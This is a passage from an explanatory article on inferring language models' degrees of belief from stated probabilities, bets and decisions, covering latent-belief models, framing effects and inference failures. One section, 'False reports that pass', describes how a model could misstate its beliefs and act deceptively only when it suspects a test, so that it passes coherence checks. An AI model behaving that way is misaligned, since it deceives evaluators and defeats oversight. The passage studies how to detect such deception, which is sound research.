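$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

The model's direct answer is 0.30, so the error is 0.06, or 20 per cent of that answer. The check does not show which of the four numbers is wrong.

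A model with these probabilities could still act on every one of them. If it did, it would accept 30 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the patient has diabetes. Someone could then combine bets on obesity with bets on diabetes that are void unless the patient is in the relevant group. Each bet would be fair by the model's own probabilities, but together they would amount to the model buying back the same ticket for 36 cents. The model would lose 6 cents whatever the patient's condition, because its choices follow its stated probabilities. Conversely, a model could calculate coherent probabilities when asked and ignore them when it decides.

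Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the same four medical tasks. As a baseline, they trained random forests on the true probabilities and applied the same calculation to the forests' predictions. The language models were typically much less coherent than the baseline. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here.

Pal and colleagues used 767 patient records to test whether models follow Bayes' rule. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and obtained a new one. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what Bayes' rule says the new probability should have been. The typical gap between the model's new probability and the calculated one ranged from about 24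 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this gap may come from the models' estimates of how likely the measurements were, which are hard to give. However, for every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. That result does not depend on those estimates, and it suggests that the models handled the added information badly. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the finding may not extend to models that reason before they answer.

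### False reports that pass

Bets at known prices could expose a model that halves every probability it states, but a model that also adjusts its choices is harder to detect. Suppose a model can tell from the notes which 30 of 100 patients are ill, but it states 30 per cent for everyone and screens each patient with the same probability. If it treats other groups similarly, with higher screening rates for higher stated probabilities, it meets both conditions, and its record is identical to that of an honest model that cannot tell the patients apart.

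Such a model can't benefit from what it knows while it keeps up the pretence, but it could pretend only when it suspected a test and use the information at other times. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated model. They regard a pass more as a failed attempt to refute the report than as proof that the model believes it. More data of the same kind would not help, so the observer needs evidence from situations that the model does not recognize as tests, or from inside the model. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, estimates agents' beliefs from their internal representations as well as from their reports.

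## Estimating a degree of belief from many different choices

Stated probabilities and decisions can both be imperfect signs of the same belief. Smolin and Wilder base a general test on this idea, assigning each case a *latent belief*, which is a hidden number between 0 and 1. An observer estimates this number from some of the model's answers and uses it to predict the others. Smolin and Wilder argue that if one number per case predicts the answers well, it is useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

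### Sixteen questions about one unknown

In the kidney domain, the sixteen questions about each of the 500 patients were:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Choose from five options between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose which of five ranges contains the probability |
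| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10 per cent |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | A missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The model answered each question once, in a separate context, after writing out its reasoning. In the Werewolf questions, the unknown was whether a given player was a werewolf, and the plain decision was whether to vote that player out. In the forecasting questions, the model read the materials of a survey experiment with two conditions, A and B. The unknown was whether the average response was higher in A, and the plain decision was which condition researchers should test again.

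The nine models were three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

### From a belief to an answer

Write z for the latent belief about a case, and let $a_j = 1$ mean that the model screens the patient or accepts the bet in question j. The probability of that choice follows a logistic equation:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

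The model's fitted threshold for a question is $1/(1+e^{\alpha_j/\beta_j})$, the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not. The slope $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the choice changes around the threshold. For example, if α = 2.77 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.2, and the model acts 16 per cent of the time at a belief of 0.1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.4. If the slope were 10 and the threshold were the same, it would almost never act at 0.1 and almost always act at 0.4.

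For the stated probability, Smolin and Wilder use a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big).$$

Its average is z, so the model's reports are right on average about its own belief. A larger φ means less noise. At a belief of 0.3 and φ = 20, the reports have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This equation also sets the scale of z, which the decisions alone could not determine. The two questions with five options use a version of the logistic equation with four cut-off points.

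The method also assumes that the answers are independent once z is known. If a model tends to accept bets on the same patients that it recommends for screening, the method has to attribute that correlation to the latent belief.

### Why the equations must be restrictive

The claim that one number, z, explains a model's answers is informative only if there are limits on how the answers can depend on z. Without such limits, an observer could write the model's thirteen yes-or-no decisions about a patient as the digits of a binary number, such as 0.0110100111010, and call that number the model's belief. The rule "the answer to question j is the jth digit" would then reproduce every decision, however erratic.

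The logistic equation rules this out because it makes every decision more likely as z rises. If the slopes are steep, a model with a low belief declines everything, and its answers switch one at a time as the belief increases. Thirteen decisions can then form only 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns. Shallower slopes allow exceptions, but the predictions get worse as exceptions become more common.

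Smolin and Wilder also tried two more flexible versions of the method. One replaced the straight line in the logistic equation with a rising line that could bend at seven points, and the other gave each case two hidden numbers. Neither predicted noticeably better in any domain, so the simpler main equations do not seem to miss much structure in these answers.

### Fitting the parameters and inferring a belief

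The observer first estimates the parameters from a set of training cases. Let θ stand for all the parameters, including those of P(z), the distribution of beliefs across cases. The estimate is the θ that makes the observed answers most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log \int_0^1 P(z)\prod_{j} \Pr(a_{ij}\mid z,\theta)\,dz.$$

The integral averages over all the beliefs the model might have about case i, because the observer does not see the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder fitted each model separately in each domain, using about 64 per cent of the cases for estimation, 16 per cent to decide when to stop and 20 per cent for testing.

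For a test case, the observer keeps the parameters fixed and applies Bayes' rule to the answers in an observed set O:

$$P(z\mid a_O) \;\propto\; P(z)\prod_{k\in O}\Pr(a_k\mid z).$$

To predict another answer, the observer averages that answer's probability over this distribution of z. The observer estimates the belief without using the answer being predicted.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a model's belief about a patient can only be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let φ be 20 and every slope be 2, and assume that the model's fitted thresholds match its instructions. The model states a probability of 0.3, accepts a bet with a threshold of 20 per cent, and declines to screen when a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, which implies a threshold of 33.3 per cent.

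| Belief | Prior | Likelihood of stating 0.3 | Probability of accepting the bet | Probability of declining to screen | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.165 | 0.953 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.99 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.61 | 0.877 | 0.360 | 0.39 |

Each posterior is the product of the four numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products across all three rows. The likelihoods for the stated probability are densities, so they can exceed 1. The average belief is 0.27.

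The observer can now predict what the model will do when told to screen if the probability is at least 10 per cent. With a slope of 2, the model screens with probability 0.50 at a belief of 0.1, 0.84 at 0.2 and 0.97 at 0.4. Weighting these probabilities by the posteriors gives an overall probability of screening of 0.87, compared with 0.70 from the prior alone.

The decisions can also correct the stated probability. If the model had declined the bet but given the same other answers, including its stated probability of 0.3, its estimated belief would have been 0.19.

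### How well one number predicts the other answers

Smolin and Wilder used the model's answers to the three probability questions to predict its thirteen decisions, and used the decisions to predict the answers. Their main measure was *concordance*, which is the share of patient pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs for which the model gave different answers to a given question. Guessing would score 0.5.

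For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with the models' positions on a general capability index. Weaker models' choices still tended to rise with the estimated belief, but gradually and with a lot of noise. The strongest models switched choices more abruptly, as an agent applying a threshold would.

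High concordance shows only that the answers rank the cases in a similar order. Because the method fits a separate threshold to every question, a model can score well while ignoring the payoffs it was given. A harder test replaces these separate thresholds with the threshold $\tau_j$ that the prompt implies:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right].$$

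Here α and β are the same for every parameterized decision. The observer can therefore fit them to bets and error costs and predict decisions with a stated threshold without seeing any examples of that wording. Smolin and Wilder tested this transfer to a new wording, to a new domain, and to both at once. For the most capable models, the ranking measure stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar questions. An observer can therefore predict a strong model's choices in a new setting from its choices in other settings, but needs examples from the new setting to predict a weak model's choices.

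A single stated probability captured most of what the full set of answers could predict, and in the best models it retained over 90 per cent of the concordance above chance. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.92, the stated probability alone would give about 0.88. Using the stated probability alone is less reliable for weak models. It also depends on curves that the researchers had already fitted to many of the model's decisions, so an observer who had only the stated probability would have to guess where the model switches from one choice to another.

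This result is compatible with the failures of stated probabilities in the medical tests described earlier, where decisions carried some information missing from those probabilities. Combining many answers reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. When Smolin and Wilder used the belief estimated from all sixteen answers, a decision added little information about the true state. For the most capable models, their figures imply that knowing the decision changed the estimated probability of kidney disease by less than 2 percentage points on average.

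### Equivalent decisions in different words

Fitted thresholds also measure how much a model's choices depend on whether a decision is framed with a threshold, with error costs or as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three versions, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B differed between versions. The fitted threshold was often higher for bets.

Suppose a model with a slope of 2 has a fitted threshold of 20 per cent for error costs and 30 per cent for bets. If its belief about a patient is 0.25, it screens 64 per cent of the time but accepts the equivalent bet only 38 per cent of the time. The same belief produces both answers, even though they look contradictory. Smolin and Wilder suggest that many weaker models similarly have degrees of belief but do not consistently translate them into the numerical scale of the instructions.

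The choices cannot show whether the wording changed the threshold or the belief, because $\alpha_j$ in the logistic equation absorbs either change.

Both changes occur in small models. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* gave six models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, the same decisions in eight equivalent framings. When the models answered without reasoning, adding payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise could explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply. Fine-tuning on worked decisions reduced both problems. But when the researchers left a whole class of framings, such as bets and trades, out of the training, the fine-tuned models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions on those framings. This suggests the models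 had partly learned how to handle particular wordings.

If a weak model has an informative belief but applies the wrong threshold, a separate program could apply the right one. Moon tried this with small open models, using the probability each assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Moon adjusted these probabilities to match observed accuracy, and a program then gave the model's answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program scored better than the prompt that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain". At 0.75 the advantage was uncertain, and when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse than the prompt. The same probability may therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy on different kinds of questions.

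Stronger models also follow thresholds in emergency medicine. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, told models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral, then inferred the ratio each model had actually used from its decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instructions closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the stated ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than instructed. Stating the equivalent probability threshold instead of the ratio gave similar results. Wilder is also an author of this paper, so its support is not fully independent, although the cases and most of the models are different.

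The three versions that Smolin and Wilder compared do not cover every framing effect. People are well known to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found this effect in all seven models it tested. Its measure of the shift in risk-taking between the two descriptions averaged 0.54 when the chance of a good outcome was 20 per cent and 0.11 when it was 80 per cent. The overall effect was larger than the variation between repeated answers, and paraphrasing the prompts did not reduce it.

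The size of this effect can depend on what other information the model has. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six models chose the safe option less often when the prompt described losses. Without extra information, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. When four cards of further information were available, the gap shrank in five of the models, from 62 points to 4 in GPT-4.1, for example, and grew slightly in GPT-4o mini, from 60 to 66. The cards may have made the models less sensitive to wording or just given them strong reasons to choose the safe option. Several of these models are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, so the results do not contradict its consistency on thresholds, but they are a reason not to assume it would be equally consistent under gain and loss descriptions.

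### The belief of a model and the belief of one run

In the main experiment, a model's sixteen answers about a patient came from sixteen separate runs, each with its own written reasoning. The latent belief is therefore what those runs share, and any difference between them counts as noise. A model could score poorly because its answers are incoherent within each run, or because the runs are each coherent but reach different views.

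To separate these explanations, Smolin and Wilder adapted an approach from *Thought Branches* (2025), which studies a model's reasoning by repeatedly resampling it. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the unknown was, without asking for a number. They then copied each piece into five new contexts and asked for a probability in each, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

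The shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case. For example, if those answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences between pieces of reasoning and differences between answers that followed the same piece would each account for a standard deviation of about 7 points.

A second experiment tested whether this matters for predicting decisions. The researchers generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. They estimated a belief from some of the answers that followed one piece, then used it to predict the remaining answers after either the same piece or a different piece about the same case. Predictions for a different piece were usually better than chance, so runs of a model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions for the same piece were generally better, sometimes much better.

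An observer who wants to know how a model usually judges a type of patient should therefore average over many runs. To predict what a particular run will do next, the observer should copy the run's text so far into a new context for each question. The answers then all come from the same point in the run, and none can influence the others.

Philosophers have debated which of these, if either, has the beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists several candidates, including the model itself, the hardware running it, and a *virtual instance* (the model as it runs in one conversation). In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs to virtual entities tied to conversation threads. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as the believer partly because its behavior varies too much between contexts to be described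 coherently.

The branching results partly support both sides, because beliefs differ between runs, but the runs in these three domains agree enough for beliefs attributed to the whole model to predict much about its choices. Chalmers's objection is stronger where contexts differ more. A model can adopt different *personas*, or characters with their own dispositions, and Beckmann and Butlin consider views on which the believer is a persona. All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts addressed the model in its ordinary role, so their results cannot distinguish the model's beliefs from those of its usual persona. To investigate the difference, an observer could assign several personas in the prompt and check whether a belief estimated under one predicts choices under another.

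### What the latent belief leaves out

The latent belief describes a model's view given fixed information, but not how far that view will move when new information arrives. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no opinion about the coin's bias, each now gives the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. After one more head, the first observer's probability rises to 60 per cent and the second's to 51 per cent.

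Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in nine open models. They gave a model evidence about a coin, followed it with 16 new tosses, and varied the proportion of heads in each part. Let a be how strongly the final prediction depended on the proportion in the old evidence, and S how strongly it depended on the proportion in the new tosses. The *weight* of the old belief, in tosses, is then

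$$w = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}.$$

For a Bayesian observer who has already seen 64 tosses, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight w is 64. In the language models, a written-out record of 64 tosses had a weight between 20 and 53. A summary with only the numbers of heads and tails had a weight between 9 and 151, although it contains the same information about the coin's bias as the record. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both the record and the summary.

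The record and the summary can therefore lead to the same prediction but still produce a framing effect once new evidence arrives. Sixteen questions about the same information would not reveal this effect. To predict how a model's choices will change with information, an observer needs to add the same new evidence to both versions and estimate the belief again.

Smolin and Wilder also limit their claims to unknowns with two possible values and to single decisions. If a patient could have any of three diseases, one number could not describe the model's belief. In a longer task, a model might gather information, act several times and revise its plans, so a belief estimated at the start might not predict the later steps. The model also had no reason to mislead anyone in any of the sixteen questions. Smolin and Wilder hope their approach will help researchers study deception, which requires a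 speaker to have beliefs, but they have not tested whether the estimated beliefs still predict behaviour when a model benefits from hiding them.

Even if the latent-belief model predicted the system's choices perfectly, we still wouldn't know how the system produces them, as with Block's machine of stored conversations. A short program could add up points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, convert the total to a probability, and compare it with each threshold. Its answers would fit the latent-belief model almost exactly.

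## Telling missing information from missing inference

If a system's choices suggest that it considers a statement unlikely, it may lack the relevant facts, or it may have them but fail to work out what follows from them. Both cases can produce the same choices. An observer who assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the system knows everything that follows from its information, can recognize only the first case.

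Suppose a prompt tells a language model that parcel 17 has a red label, and that if parcel 17 has a red label, it is in the north depot. Call the first statement p and the conclusion, that the parcel is in the north depot, q. For 0.60 points, the model can buy a ticket that pays 1 point if q is true. It buys the ticket in 30 per cent of runs. If the prompt states q outright instead of the two premises, the model buys in 95 per cent of runs, and if the prompt gives no facts about the parcel, it buys in 5 per cent. (These rates are invented. A current model would rarely miss such a short inference, so a real test would need a longer one.)

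### How assuming omniscience distorts the result

If both premises are true, the label is red and the parcel is in the north depot, and buying the ticket is certain to earn 0.40 points. An omniscient model that accepted both premises and wanted points would buy it, so the observer has to find another reason for the refusals.

The observer might decide that the model is ignorant. In Smolin and Wilder's logistic equation, with a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0.60, a buying rate of 30 per cent implies a belief in q of about 0.50. An omniscient agent's beliefs must also satisfy

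$$P(q) \;\ge\; P(p) + P(\text{if } p \text{ then } q) - 1,$$

because q can be false only if at least one premise is false. If P(q) is 0.50, the probabilities of the two premises add up to at most 1.50, so at least one of them is 0.75 or lower. The observer would report that the model missed or doubted a premise, even if it was certain of both.

A measure of information use would make the model look inattentive even if it had taken in every sentence. Suppose half the prompts in a test imply q and the other half imply that the parcel is elsewhere, and the model buys in 30 per cent of runs with the first kind and 5 per cent with the second. Its choices then carry 0.085 bits of information about the parcel's location, out of 1 bit available. An observer working from revealed posteriors would conclude that only about 9 per cent of the information reached the choice.

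If the observer has confirmed that the model accepts both premises, the only remaining explanation is strange preferences. The model would have to value declining the ticket at more than 0.40 points. But it usually buys the same ticket at the same price when the prompt states q, so its preferences would have to depend on how the facts are worded.

Someone who mistakes a failure of inference for ignorance or inattention will give the model more documents or repeat the facts, which may not help if the model already has everything it needs and fails to put it together. We can drop the assumption of omniscience and still use probabilities. For instance, *On Learning to Prove* (2019) constructs a probability distribution that can give logically equivalent sentences different values. The models with impossible worlds in the next section are another approach.

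### Five explanations for the refusals

The model may not have read a premise, or it may have read the premise and doubted it. It may have accepted both premises without combining them, or drawn the conclusion without acting on it. It may also dislike risk. Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the prompt:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Result in the example |
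|---|---|---|---|
| Premise unread | Bet on whether the prompt contains each premise | The model often declines | Buys in 98% of runs for both |
| Premise disbelieved | Bet on whether each premise is true, at a price of 0.90 | It often declines | Buys in 96% and 94% |
| Premises not combined | Allow written reasoning before the choice | It buys the ticket on q much more often | Rises from 30% to 93% |
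| Conclusion not acted on | Ask in a separate context whether q is true | It says yes much more often than it buys | Says yes in 32% |
| Dislike of risk | State an 80% chance of winning instead of the premises | It often declines | Buys in 91% |
| | Keep the premises and cut the stake to a hundredth | It buys more often | Buys in 31% |

The example's results indicate that the model did not combine the premises. If it maximizes its average score and pays 0.90 for each premise, it gives each a probability of at least 0.90. By the inequality above, an omniscient model would then give q a probability of at least 0.80 and gain at least 0.20 points on average by buying the ticket. The model also buys when the prompt states an 80 per cent chance of winning, so a dislike of risk does not explain the refusals.

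Longer arguments require stronger evidence about the premises. Ten premises with a probability of 0.95 each guarantee a probability of only 0.50 for a conclusion that needs all of them. To guarantee 0.60, each premise would need a probability of at least 0.96. The bet on a rule should also repeat the rule's exact wording, because a paraphrase might require the inference that the observer wants to test.

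Asking about a premise can make a model look for it. A model that missed the red label when pricing the ticket on q might find it when offered a bet on the label. The premise bets therefore show what the model can retrieve, which may not be what it used to price the ticket. Allowing written reasoning has a similar drawback, because the model may reread the prompt and find a premise it missed, as well as combine the premises.

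Experiments in which the model chooses what to read show more clearly what information it had. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the first prompt lists the names of seven information cards, and the model picks up to a fixed number of them. The next prompt contains only those cards and asks for a decision. Facts on the other cards cannot have influenced the decision, although the model may still fail to use facts on the cards it picked.

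*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates gathering information from drawing conclusions. In its task, the model samples from up to four buttons, one of which shows red more often than the others, and then says which button is biased. An observer can calculate the best answer from the samples the model drew. The model made a poor inference if its answer is worse than that, and it gathered poor evidence if the samples were uninformative. Written reasoning brought the models' inferences closer to people's, but a gap persisted between how models and people gathered information.

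The question about q needs its own context because a model's answer to one question can affect its answer to the next. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise conclusions after new information, asked models whether a conclusion still followed and then how the new information had affected it. Some models seemed to know the effect but not to use it in their first answer. When *DERELAB* reversed the order of the questions, accuracy on the effect fell substantially in the three models that had shown this pattern most strongly, so much of their apparent knowledge had come from the answer they had just given.

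All six models in that experiment also handled updates that agreed with their prior beliefs better than conflicting ones, in either order. Using arbitrary facts, such as the colour of a parcel's label, reduces the risk that prior beliefs will interfere.

The check for a dislike of risk should use the same story as the main test. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models three mathematically identical scenarios and found that framing effects differed in size, and even in direction, from one scenario to another. A model's caution about a medical gamble may therefore reveal little about its caution with parcels.

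The observer can also vary the ticket price to find out why the model buys 30 per cent of the time. The model may be about half sure of q in every run, or it may draw the inference in only some runs. If it buys 95 per cent of the time when it draws the inference and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, as it would without any facts, then it draws the inference in about 28 per cent of runs, since 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30. At a price of 0.80, a model that is half sure in every run would buy only about 6 per cent of the time, assuming the same slope of 2. A model that draws the inference in only some runs would still buy about 30 per cent of the time.

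### Adding a statement that already follows

A simpler test, like adding the body mass index to a patient's height and weight, keeps both premises and adds q. Since q already follows from an information set I that contains the premises, the larger set leaves exactly the same states open:

$$S(I \cup \{q\}) = S(I).$$

An omniscient model that accepts the premises should therefore buy equally often with and without the extra statement. If the statement raises the rate from 30 to 94 per cent, that is a framing effect, most likely because the model had not drawn the conclusion in many of the runs without the statement.

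The weakness of this test is that the added statement may act as emphasis or a hint. It directs the model to the parcel's location, and it may suggest which answer the experimenter wants. The observer can measure these effects with other additions:

| Sentence added to the two premises | Buying rate |
|---|---|
| (none) | 30% |
| "Parcel 17 is in the north depot." | 94% |
| "Parcel 17 has a red label." (repeated) | 34% |
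| "Think about where parcel 17 is." | 45% |
| "A visitor who knows nothing about the parcels guesses the north depot." | 41% |

In this example, stating the conclusion raises the rate by 49 points more than the most effective control does. That difference probably underestimates the effect of the missing inference, because the instruction to think about the parcel may lead the model to draw the conclusion in more runs. If so, part of that instruction's 15-point effect also comes from inferences the model would otherwise have missed.

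Doubt about the premises can produce the same result in an omniscient model. Suppose that, because of this doubt, the model gives q a probability of only 0.56 after reading the premises, and so declines the ticket at 0.60. If it treats the added statement as a separate report that has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable and is uninformative otherwise, its probability for q rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.82, and it buys the ticket. The observer should therefore run the premise bets before interpreting the effect of a redundant statement.

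If the added statement has no effect, the model may have already drawn the conclusion, or it may have ignored the statement. The rate after q alone helps distinguish these cases.

### Redundant information in stock forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a version of this test with stated probabilities. Each prompt listed 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The researchers asked 14 related questions, each in a separate context, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025.

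They measured how much someone could be sure of winning, per point staked, by betting against the model's probabilities. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one wins a third of the gap, or 0.011 points, whatever the return is.

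This guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to move furthest. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models tested, averaged 0.0021, so its probabilities typically needed to move by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points.

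The redundant information was a table of how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range. The model could have counted these from the list, but adding the table significantly reduced incoherence. Another version of the prompt told the model to count the returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point, which greatly increased incoherence. Emphasis on past frequencies therefore does not explain why the table helped. More likely, it helped because the model counted unreliably, or did not count, when each question arrived in a separate context.

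The table may also have helped by giving the model the same starting numbers for every question. Without it, the model might have used different reasonable methods for different questions. The test cannot distinguish this explanation from poor counting, and it measured the consistency of the model's reports rather than of its choices.

Irrelevant text also affected the results. Adding that the person requesting the forecast had drunk coffee that morning significantly increased incoherence, so a prompt with no added statement would be a poor control for the redundant statement. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

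Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same. The researchers compared complete sets, which included every part of a larger event, with incomplete sets, which left some parts out. The guaranteed profit was higher for the complete sets, by 0.001 for events involving two stocks and by 0.002 for events on two days. But incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 of the simpler next-day questions in one prompt, which shows that it could respect the connections when it was given all the questions together.

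### Adding background facts and using facts from training

An observer can also add a missing premise instead of a conclusion. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 108 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. A second version of the questions added facts such as "every triangle has exactly three sides". GPT-4 answered 75.9 per cent correctly without these facts and 76.2 per cent with them. Always answering "no" would have scored 50.9 per cent. This suggests that GPT-4's errors came from poor inference rather than ignorance of basic geometry.

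The researchers found no significant difference between versions for most models and concluded that the models' answers were largely stable. But their test only detects whether more answers change in one direction than in the other. A model could change 20 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right and still show no significant difference. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

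Facts learned in training are harder to control. Berglund and colleagues reported the best-known example, the *reversal curse*, in 2023. A model that learned a fact in one direction, such as that A is the parent of B, often failed when asked who B's parent was. This can look like a failure to draw a one-step inference.

Later studies suggest that reversal failures come from how models store and retrieve facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of relations and attributed the failures to word order in training rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. Training on both orders nearly removed the difference. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that models still seemed to store the two directions as separate entries even after training methods reduced the problem. Such a model may be unable to retrieve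 the premise when asked the reverse question, so the failure is closer to missing information. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids this problem, although *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found that small models such as GPT-2 still had difficulty with reversals.

### Equivalent questions in separate contexts

A model may give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the probability of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and it gave 3 per cent. When they asked in a separate context whether the death toll would "reach four figures", it gave 10 per cent. Gemma 4 31B gave 20 per cent for the first question and 10 per cent for the second.

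The researchers tested three models on ten pairs of equivalent questions, and on questions about opposites and nested events, such as a share price falling below 150 and below 140 dollars. When the models answered related questions in separate contexts, their answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for most combinations of model and question type. When the models answered them in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in only one.

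The high rate in separate contexts is weaker evidence of framing effects than it appears. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation and used a sampling temperature of 0.7, so asking the same question twice could also have produced different numbers. They report no such comparison. Some of the pairs were also not quite equivalent. In one pair, the first question was whether courts would "block" a set of voting restrictions and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

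The improvement within one conversation suggests that the models can apply the rules of probability when related answers are in the same context. It doesn't show that they hold the same belief across separate conversations, because a model could adjust its second answer to fit the first. Smolin and Wilder's tests used separate contexts, and the strongest models' answers were largely consistent.

### Changing the reasoning budget

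If only the amount of reasoning changes and the prompt does not, the model has the same information in both conditions. Filbry and colleagues used this comparison in invented worlds where a model identifies proteins from measurements. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and all the statistics needed to apply Bayes' rule.

In one example, a measurement of −1.4657 had a probability density of 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two candidates. All four proteins were equally likely at the start, so the correct probability of Xylocorein was 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning. An observer who assumed that 0.643 followed correctly from the evidence would infer that the evidence favoured Xylocorein by only 1.8 to 1, when the correct ratio was 29 to 1.

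The full experiment had 40 runs, each with eight candidate proteins and up to six measurements. The researchers compared each model with a program that applied Bayes' rule to the measurements the model had chosen. Both had the same evidence, so any difference between their beliefs reflects inference. A second program chose its own measurements, so comparing the model with that program also captures the effect of gathering poor evidence.

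Without reasoning, all five models made large inference errors. After the last measurement, they gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the second program did. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the correct beliefs when it was on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the second program throughout. Its remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

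More reasoning was not enough when the calculation required a computer simulation. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognized that it needed to simulate the measurements, but could not run code. It described a simulation anyway and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it used a rough argument that gave two proteins a probability of zero, although their correct probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26. An observer using tests of certainty would find that the model had ruled those proteins out and might wrongly conclude that it had evidence against them. When the model could run Python, its estimates were within about 0.015 of the correct values.

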